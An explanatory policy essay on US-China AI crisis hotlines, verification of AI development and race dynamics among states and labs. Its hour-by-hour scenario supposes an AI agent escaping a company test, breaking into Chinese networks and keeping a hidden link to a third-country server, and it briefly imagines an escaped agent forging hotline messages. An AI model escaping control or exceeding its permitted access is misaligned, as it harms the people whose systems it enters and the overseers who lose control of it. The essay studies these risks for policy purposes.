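On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, after it had drifted across the country for days. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The equipment was working, but Beijing refused the call. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China treated talking as conditional on good behaviour, while the Americans wanted to talk because relations had become so bad.

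Earlier crises had also disrupted contact between the two governments. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, the US ambassador tried for hours to reach Chinese officials who would discuss it. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled several sets of military talks, including regular meetings on safety at sea.

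Part of the problem is that a Chinese officer who answers a foreign call isn't authorised to improvise a national position. The leadership decides what to say, and may want to investigate first, so the officer is safer saying nothing. Some Chinese analysts also object to crisis mechanisms in principle. They argue that a reliable hotline would encourage American ships and planes to come closer to China, as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver. This objection is less convincing for accidents at AI companies, because the companies aren't deliberately testing how China will respond.

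Even if somebody answers the hotline, the message may be a lie. Governments have passed off spying as an accident before, so a rival that is told an incident was accidental will want evidence. After the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the United States said it was a weather aircraft that had strayed off course, until Khrushchev revealed that he had the pilot. In 2023 China said that its balloon over the United States was a weather airship that the wind had carried off course. American analysts later thought the wind might really have changed the balloon's route, so the explanation could have been true about the route but false about the purpose.

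A government may also have nothing to report yet, because AI companies learn about their own accidents first. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, which would be far too slow for a hotline. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours. But those rules mainly cover incidents on an operator's own network, and an escaped AI agent may do its damage on another network.

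### Designing a channel people will use

Better design can make a government less likely to stay silent, though it can't make it honest. The most useful change would be to separate receiving a message from responding to it. Beijing could refuse Austin's call because a call requires two people to talk. A written alert can arrive whether or not anyone wants a conversation, and a duty officer with standing permission could confirm receipt without taking a position on its contents. The two governments could also promise to keep this minimum service running when they suspend other talks.

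They would need to agree on categories of incident before an emergency. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the countries lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, so one side could misread a technical event as an attack. A simple scheme might look like this:

| Situation | First message | Minimum content |
|---|---|---|
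| An AI agent may be in the other country's military, energy or financial networks | Within an hour of the first credible sign | Known addresses, steps to stop it, time of next message |
| An agent has entered another foreign network, with no sign of serious damage | Within six hours | The same |
| An agent has escaped its developer's control, but its location is unknown | Within a day | What to look for and whom to contact |
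| A government finds an intruder that may have come from the other country | At any time | A question, with enough detail for companies to search their records |

These deadlines are illustrative, but they involve a trade-off between speed and accuracy. An early message will often contain errors, but a sender that waits for certainty may speak only after the other side has retaliated. Marking the first message as provisional would let both sides correct it later without treating it as a lie. The governments should also treat an unfamiliar network as sensitive until they learn otherwise, because the sender may not know what a Chinese server is for.

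The last row of the table covers companies that don't yet know what their agents have done. A question from Beijing could prompt a search like Anthropic's after OpenAI's announcement, if Washington had a list of companies to call and the authority to make them answer.

The people at each end of the hotline matter too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test AI models often lack the authority to make decisions and the officials who have it often can't assess the models. It lists at least nine American bodies with something to contribute, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury. Trade negotiators alone would have trouble answering a question about malicious code, and a technical laboratory could not promise that the US Navy would hold back. One solution is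 a permanent duty desk that can reach both technical experts and decision-makers within minutes.

The technical staff would have to decide what to share. EconoTimes also reports that Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, thinks cooperation might start with limited technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. The addresses an agent used and the digital fingerprints of its files would help a victim remove it. The victim does not need the model's weights or an account of how the company trained it.

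Both sides must also be sure that a message is real. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks on Mumbai, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. AI can now imitate a minister's voice far better than most hoaxers can. If an escaped AI agent could forge messages on the hotline, having the hotline would be more dangerous than having none. A secure channel would use secret keys that officials had exchanged by hand, and equipment separate from the internet. For the most serious alerts, an embassy could confirm the message by a second route.

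Regular drills would reveal which of these arrangements didn't work. Operators on the Moscow line exchanged test messages every hour. An AI drill should begin with an alarm at a company and end when the right officer in the other capital has read the alert, because a message can reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995 Russia's early-warning system mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible nuclear missile. Norway had notified Moscow of the launch in advance, but nobody had told the radar operators.

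A Chinese scholar at Tsinghua University has also proposed joint or parallel exercises, along with talks on shared terminology, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Parallel exercises, which each country would run alone, would be easier to start because neither would have to show the other how its command system works. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want the two governments to develop "a habit of talking" before they need it.

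### A runaway agent, hour by hour

Suppose that during a tense week over Taiwan, an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company. It gets into the servers of a Chinese shipping firm that also carries fuel for the navy. With a well-designed channel, the next few hours might go like this:

1. The company's monitoring raises an alarm. Forty minutes later an engineer confirms that the agent has reached a machine in China, begins to cut off its access and calls the American duty desk.
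2. At one hour, the desk sends its first alert. It lists the affected addresses and explains that the agent came from a private company, and that no government agency is known to have ordered the intrusion. It promises another message within an hour and asks China not to attack the listed American servers before then.
3. Ten minutes later the Chinese duty officer confirms receipt, without accepting the explanation, and alerts the people who defend military networks.
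4. At an hour and a half, technical staff send the fingerprints of the agent's files. They also say that the company will cut its last known connection at exactly two hours.
5. The connection goes dead on time, but Chinese staff notice that one machine is still sending data to a rented server in a third country. They report this to the Americans, who had not known about it and now ask the server's owner to shut it down.
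6. Three days later the company's full account reaches Beijing through the same desk, with a list of what it still doesn't know.

The Chinese analysts would still have reason to be suspicious. An intelligence agency could also switch off its own agent at an agreed time, so the dead connection shows only that the sender had some control over the agent. The list of addresses and fingerprints is better evidence because it lets the Chinese find and remove the intruder everywhere, and a spy who had worked hard to get in would be reluctant to give up that access. But an agency could sacrifice one operation to protect another, so Beijing would probably keep searching.

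The exchange would be most valuable in the first two hours, when Chinese commanders might otherwise have to guess whether the intrusion was preparation for an attack on their navy. They could instead block the agent and wait for the next message. But the example assumes that the company notices the intrusion within minutes, whereas OpenAI needed nine days, and nobody can send a warning over the hotline before the intrusion is discovered.

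### Why a hotline is not arms control

Lonergan argues that the planned dialogue and channel are confidence-building measures and should be judged as such. They would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of power between the two, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

The US-Soviet summit in Moscow in May 1972 produced an example of each approach. The Incidents at Sea agreement, signed on 25 May, set rules for how captains should behave but did not limit how many warships each country could build. It was more formal than many confidence-building measures, but it worked like one. The next day the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each only two missile-defence sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. This was arms control because it limited what the countries could have, and each could check the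 other's compliance by satellite.

Lonergan's distinction explains why a hotline is comparatively easy to agree on. Neither the United States nor China has to give up a model, a chip or a training run. Bessent could therefore defend the agreement on military AI while insisting that American companies must keep their lead, and the Commerce Department could tighten chip restrictions in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. China also has reasons to want fewer misunderstandings. In a 2021 position paper, it listed "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" among the risks of military AI.

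The same distinction limits what a hotline can do about a race. It helps a government that might attack because it has misunderstood an accident. It does much less for one that has correctly concluded that its rival is close to a decisive advantage, because a hotline does not stop the rival's project. Suppose Beijing suspected that an American company had fully automated its AI research and asked Washington whether this was true. Washington would have good reason to say no whether or not it was true, so Beijing would need its own way to check the answer.

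## What could rivals verify about each other's AI development?

Verification means checking, by technical or human means, that a party is doing what it declared or agreed to do. In AI, a country would mainly want to check that its rival has declared all its AI chips, is using its data centres as it says it is, has kept every training run within agreed limits, and has no secret sites.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out an early plan for verifying how AI models are trained. AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare these copies with the developer's training records. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could collect thousands of them outside the system.

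*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader scheme with six "layers": security features inside chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Each layer, if fully built, could check all the claims on its own. The scheme covers only large projects, which use thousands of chips for months. A cheating government would also exploit the scheme's weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of secret sites, the government would build a secret site.

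| Method | What it mainly checks | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large secret sites | In use |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | All four claims | Could start within a year |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Feasible if factories cooperate |
| Visiting inspectors | Chip counts and suspected sites | Familiar from nuclear agreements |
| Power monitoring | What a known site is running | Mostly simulations |
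| Re-running samples of training | Whether training records are true | Research stage |
| Network monitoring | What a known site is running | Research stage |
| On-chip devices | What each chip is running | On sale, but not secure against a state |
| AI-assisted inspection | Records too long or secret for people to read | Early idea |

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), concludes that the available verification methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing these methods.

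### Where are the chips?

New chips are fairly easy to count because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at these plants could record each chip's identity number, track the chip to a declared data centre, and later visit to check whether a random sample was still there.

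Inspectors may need to check only a small sample of a country's declared chips to detect that some are missing. If the country has declared a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, checking 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If it has moved only 1,000, inspectors have to check about 3,000 for the same chance. This works only if the owner can't predict which chips inspectors will choose and can't replace missing chips with cheap ones that carry forged serial numbers.

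Existing chips are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would still be unaccounted for, and a secret project might need only tens of thousands.

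A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A cheat can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. However, someone who extracted the key could put it in a small device at the declared site and use the chip elsewhere. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia said it had built optional software that estimates location from such delays. The software may help catch smugglers, but China is unlikely to accept an American company's software as proof of where American chips are.

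### What is a data centre running?

During AI training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and calculate again, so a data centre's power use rises and falls at a fairly regular rate. Power use usually doesn't follow this pattern when the chips are answering customers' questions, so a meter outside the building may be enough to tell the two apart.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had measured how often detecting AI training from power use would raise a false alarm. Climate models and other scientific computing might look much like AI training. Six months later, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a detector on simulated power data and estimated what it would cost an operator to defeat it. An operator could, for example, fill pauses in training with useless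 calculations or use batteries to smooth out its demand. A harder test would use a real data centre whose owner was trying to evade detection.

Even a perfect detector of AI training might miss automated AI research, because agents that write code and analyse results would probably use power in much the same way as a customer service chatbot. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to know what the agents were working on.

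Sensors can also show whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity. If 100,000 chips ran all month and the owner declares work that needed only 80,000, the owner has to explain what the other 20,000 were doing. A cheat could claim that its code was inefficient, so inspectors would also have to know how fast the work should run. If their estimate could be wrong by 5 percent, secret work on 5,000 chips might escape notice.

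Network monitoring gives more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a monitor on the link between a data centre and the outside world to take a digital fingerprint of the data going in and out. The owner would later declare the data, and inspectors could check that it matched the fingerprints and re-run a sample to see whether the declared model produced the outputs. This would reveal much less about agents that worked inside the data centre for weeks and sent out little data. Monitors between individual chips would record that work, but Baker and colleagues say manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware that carries those signals. The owner would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key.

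The most detailed records would come from the chips themselves. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a record of every job. A stricter version would make the chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a new licence. Several companies already sell chips with some of these features, but attackers keep finding ways around them. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's security technology in 2024. Hardware defects often can't be fixed, and replacing four million of Nvidia's advanced H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. A rival might also suspect that the manufacturer had built in a backdoor.

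### Did a training run exceed the limit?

The size of a training run, measured in operations, is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they run. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes that an H100 chip runs at 40 percent of its full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, far above the limit of 10²⁴ proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) but far below the limit of 10²⁷ in some other proposals.

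To check a declared run, inspectors could repeat small parts of it:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, along with the code and data it used. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, so that it can't change the files later.
2. After the run, the inspectors choose some of the intervals between copies at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust starts from the copy at the beginning of each chosen interval and repeats the training.
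4. The inspectors compare the result with the developer's next copy. A large difference suggests that the records are false.

If 5 percent of the intervals are false, checking 60 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false interval. In a run with 10,000 intervals, checking 60 means repeating less than 1 percent of the work.

A developer might still cheat by constructing a series of model copies that passes the test without doing the training. Different chips also produce slightly different results from the same calculation, so inspectors have to accept small discrepancies, and a developer could try to hide changes within that margin.

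The simplest way to cheat is to declare one training run honestly and leave out another. A developer could also split a large run among several cloud companies so that each part stayed below the limit. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says this would be hard to detect unless the cloud companies shared information. The developers of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, needed to combine results only once every 38 minutes, and a cheat could combine them even less often.

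### Could there be a secret site?

Satellites work well for finding data centres that use at least about 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100 chips. A data centre that size fits into a 2,000-square-metre building but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. One program for finding data centres in satellite images recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. These results are for sites that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out.

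A developer could also spread a project over many small sites, each training its own copy of the model and occasionally exchanging improvements with the others. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes newer versions of this technique that can keep working when hardware fails and can run on a mixture of chips.

Parshall examined whether the electricity grid would reveal such sites. A site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Utilities have found loads like this before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers stole electricity at up to 4,000 sites of roughly this size. The utility compared the power entering each part of the network with the power recorded by customers' meters, then searched where the difference was largest. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

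A careful cheat would put each site on the same electricity meter as a factory or large office that uses at least five times as much power as the site. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, it would need about 130 of the 16-chip sites. Parshall estimates that 235,000 places in the United States could conceal one, but inspectors who visited fewer than 3,000 of them at random each year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years. Any one site is hard to find, but inspectors have many chances to catch a project that needs so many. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 sites, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance of finding one. US workplace safety inspectors already make about 30,000 visits a year.

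These figures assume that a visit always detects a site if one is there, and that the grid data are honest. That is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company on its own territory, but not when the government is running the secret project, because it could falsify the data or generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

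A government might hide its computers underwater, though *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether this would work on the scale needed to train frontier models. Baker and colleagues note that few companies have experience building such sites, and that their staff could report the project. A government that wanted to cheat might therefore prefer to disguise a data centre as another kind of facility. To find disguised data centres, foreign inspectors would need the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice. They could also visit declared data centres during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to check that nobody was adding a hidden room.

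### Whistleblowers and AI inspectors

A secret project also has to keep its staff quiet. Baker and colleagues suggest a whistleblower programme in which employees could privately read parts of their employer's declarations and would regularly meet inspectors in person. Because everyone would attend these meetings, the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Rewards and protection would encourage people to speak. Employees might also expose violations by accident if they gave inspectors answers that contradicted their colleagues'.

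The more people work on a secret AI project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 model. If each of 300 people on a secret project had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 78 percent. With 30 people, it falls to 14 percent. The real chance could be much lower if the government picked loyal staff and watched them closely, or threatened their families. Reports from staff are the verification method closest to being ready, but they become less likely as AI takes over research and projects need fewer people, although people would still have to build and repair the data centres.

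AI could also help the inspectors. An AI system could read millions of lines of code inside a sealed computer, ask for further tests, and report only whether the developer had complied, so no human inspector would see the code. But both governments would have to trust the AI. A developer might plant text in its own files to mislead it, and an AI built by one side might favour that side. Each government could supply its own AI, and they could investigate whenever the two disagreed, but this would not help if the same trick fooled both.

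### Why faster progress makes cheating easier

Suppose these methods together give inspectors a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project. The chance that it stays hidden for 24 months is 0.9²⁴, or 8 percent, so inspectors have a 92 percent chance of finding it in that time. If the project needs only six months, they have a 47 percent chance. To reach 92 percent in six months, they would need a monthly chance of 34 percent.

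This calculation assumes that the chance of discovery stays the same every month, which is probably too optimistic. Suppose half of all secret projects have an 18 percent monthly chance of discovery and the other, better-hidden half have only a 2 percent chance. The average is still 10 percent at the start, but after 24 months inspectors would have found only 69 percent of the projects. They would find most of the easier ones within a year, and most of those left would be very hard to find.

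The length of a secret project would depend partly on how fast the field is moving. A developer that spends too long on one training run will lose to somebody who starts later with better chips and methods. Parshall calculates that, at the current rate of progress, no run longer than about four and a half months is worth starting. With the same 10 percent monthly chance of detection, inspectors would find 38 percent of projects in that time. If an international agreement slowed progress sharply, the limit on a run would rise to about two years, giving inspectors longer to find it. The agreement would therefore be hardest to verify at the beginning, before progress had slowed.

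Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a project needs. Parshall puts current algorithmic progress at a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years, and a project that a satellite could find now would look like a hospital in satellite images. Inspectors could respond by lowering the limit, but then they would have to monitor many more harmless projects. Baker and colleagues don't expect any fixed limit to work indefinitely. They think verification can delay dangerous capabilities and give countries time to prepare defences.

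### How much would inspectors learn?

Access that lets a rival confirm compliance may also help it steal secrets or choose targets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it endangers either side's security. Often no level of access meets both conditions. One of their cases is Iraq in the 1990s, where American spies used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998, the United States bombed some of those services' buildings.

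How much access is enough depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Parshall gives the rule that a government will cheat if its chance of being caught is below

gain / (gain + penalty)

If undetected cheating would bring a gain of 100 and the penalty for being caught is 50, the chance of detection has to be above 67 percent to deter cheating. If the gain is 300, the chance has to be above 86 percent. The table gives invented figures for three levels of access.

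| Access | Chance of catching a cheat | Loss from exposed secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | 0 |
| Inspectors also count chips | 70% | 10 |
| Inspectors also re-run training | 90% | 40 |

Suppose an effective agreement is worth 30 to each country, not counting lost secrets. If a country could gain 100 by cheating, counting chips is enough to deter it. Each country loses secrets worth only 10, so both should sign. If a country could gain 300 by cheating, inspectors also have to re-run training. Each country then loses secrets worth 40, which is more than the agreement is worth. So the more valuable superintelligence seems, the harder it is to agree on inspections, even if both countries would prefer to stop.

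Vaynman and Volpe apply this reasoning to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where any inspection close enough to tell civilian from military uses would reveal too much about a country's economy and armed forces. An inspector in a nuclear power station, by contrast, learns very little about the country's tanks and aircraft. Because of this difference, Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

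Vaynman and Volpe's argument is convincing for algorithms and training data, but less so for chips, because counting chips doesn't reveal how a company trains its models. They also say that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on specialised factories, but the dominance of TSMC and ASML suggests otherwise.

Technology might also allow close inspection to expose fewer secrets. Baker and colleagues describe a sealed computing centre in which the inspectors control the machines, so they can trust the results, and the inspected country controls the exits, so no secrets can leave. Only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", would come out. The UK AI Security Institute has already piloted a confidential test of a model with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. If such a centre reduced the loss in the table's last row from 40 to 15, the countries could agree even when cheating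 would gain 300. But neither the United States nor China has much reason to trust the design until experts on both sides have tried hard to break it.

Even with a sealed centre, verification could expose data centres to attack. A government planning sabotage could use a list of declared data centres, and hackers could get in through a monitoring device. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Those bases were hard to destroy all at once, whereas a few drones can close an unprotected data centre for months. However, satellites can already find the largest sites, so a declaration would mainly expose the smaller ones.

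Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military AI look different from civilian AI. They compare the two to nuclear missiles and space rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union launched both from similar sites. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, so each country could easily tell them apart. Governments could likewise run military AI on separate networks and special hardware, or give it digital markings. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would set these standards and impose stricter terms on outsiders. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. Separating military from civilian AI could help rivals count each other's AI weapons. It would help much less with a race to superintelligence, because the most worrying project might be in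 a civilian company's ordinary data centre.

### When more information raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, found that information can make an AI race more dangerous, so verification may not always make it safer. In the paper's model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Chance determines each team's ability, and each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster that harms everyone.

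The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams that each consider losing as bad as a disaster. In the first column, ability ranges from 0 to 1, so a team can make up for any gap in ability by cutting corners. In the second, it ranges from 0 to 2, so ability matters more.

| What each team knows | Ability from 0 to 1 | Ability from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's ability | 50% | 0% |
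| Only its own ability | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' abilities | 67% | 42% |

Suppose both teams know that one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, the other team can win by choosing a level just under 0.6. The leader therefore has to lower its own level to 0.3, where its rival can't win even by dropping to zero. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. If the lead were 0.8, it would be only 20 percent. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to lower its safety level, because a small cut is unlikely to decide the race.

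If the teams in this model are less hostile, though, it can be safer for each to know both abilities than only its own. The model also leaves out most of what verification is for. The teams learn about each other's ability but can't watch each other's safety work, and they can't change course or punish a rival when it cuts corners. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, by contrast, being able to detect acceleration helps both countries hold back. Inspectors should therefore report whether a country has kept to the agreed limits without revealing how capable its best model is.

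Inspections could also affect a race by leaking technology to the country that is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on international races for risky technologies, examines what happens when that country catches up. In the paper's model, two states learn about a technology gradually and partly by chance. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or use what it has. Choosing a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both.

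If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the risk rises when the weaker state catches up, because until then it has little reason to gamble. If they are very hostile and the weaker state is close behind, the risk falls when it catches up, because it no longer has to cut corners to have a chance. China's position as a capable second resembles this case if hostility is high enough. But the model doesn't establish how high that is, so a government can't use it to predict whether a leak that helps the weaker state catch up would raise or lower the risk.

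Even sharing safety research can increase the total risk. Stafford and colleagues find that when a technology becomes somewhat safer, states may use a more powerful and dangerous version than they would have risked before. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the total risk. Very hostile states reach that level sooner because they were already taking large risks, so a safer design is less likely to lead them to take more. Their hostility still makes the race more dangerous overall.

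## Do companies deter, signal and escalate as states do?

Private companies build most of the systems that rival governments worry about, and in some ways they compete as states do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind fear being overtaken, study each other's models and respond to each other's releases. But a company can't lawfully use force against a competitor, and it has to answer to courts, investors and its own government.

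### What a company can do to a rival

A company that protects its model weights well deters thieves by denial, and one known for suing over stolen secrets deters them by punishment. Neither method discourages a competitor from training a better model, because that is legal.

Companies use milder sanctions than states do. In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Meta spent that year hiring researchers away from its competitors, including Shengjia Zhao of OpenAI, who became Meta's chief scientist. Companies also lobby for rules that would hurt their rivals, and they accuse each other in public. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called rival laboratories' discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

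Companies can also use recruitment to press rivals to be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He is judging his own strategy, which depends on researchers being scarce and caring about safety.

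Companies can also escalate inadvertently. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview and did not expect it to attract much attention, but Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried to release their own chatbot. Three years later, OpenAI declared a code red over Google's Gemini 3.

Losing is less frightening for a company than for a state. A company's owners can sell it, and its staff can go to work for the winner. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. It's hard to imagine a government promising this.

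### Why each company waits for the others

In an assurance game, each player would rather cooperate than take advantage of the others, but only if it is confident that they will cooperate too. The table gives invented payoffs for one of two AI companies.

| Own choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 7 | 4 |

A company facing these payoffs should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 57 percent likely to do the same. The required confidence rises with the number of companies. If a single racer is enough to spoil the arrangement and the companies decide independently, each of four companies has to be 83 percent sure that each of the others will slow down, and each of eight has to be 92 percent sure.

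Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If so, a company would gain more by racing while the others held back than by holding back with them, so better information would not be enough to prevent a race without a penalty for racing.

The companies' statements fit an assurance game. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) quotes an Anthropic essay in which the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share prospectus similarly, concluding that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that improves itself.

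However, a company in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same conditional promise, because it requires nothing of the company until everyone else has stopped. Nobody has yet been able to test such a promise. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

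American companies should find it easier to reassure each other than governments do, because one government has the power to inspect them all. It has no such power over Chinese developers, so an American company that trusted its domestic rivals completely might still race against Chinese ones.

### What the safety frameworks promise

Leading developers publish frameworks that set out the safeguards they will require as their models become more capable. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. But Anthropic reserved some freedom to loosen its rules if other developers behaved recklessly.

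Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The company makes safety recommendations for the whole industry in the policy but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Three of Anthropic's promises now depend on what competitors do.

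| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
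| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or that dramatically accelerates AI progress.

The promise to match careful competitors is a written commitment to cooperate if others do, as in an assurance game. The promise to delay when Anthropic has a lead is weaker than it looks, because the company can stop waiting once a rival catches up. If it were four months ahead, it would be promising at most about four months of delay. It may never have to delay at all, because the promise depends on clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, which would be hard to find. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*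 (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

Although Anthropic has said since version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, none of the three promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when racing is most dangerous.

OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction, by letting the company relax its requirements. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. If every company kept that last condition, a reckless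 release would lower other companies' standards only part of the way to the reckless developer's level. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. In May 2026 OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It has since revised the framework twice, most recently in April 2026 (version 3.1). An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the higher security standard as an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement and has limited accountability to outsiders. A competitor would therefore have trouble telling whether Google DeepMind was holding back.

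A company can also change its promises much faster than a state can leave most treaties. The United States had to give six months' notice before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026.

### From a letter to a six-week delay

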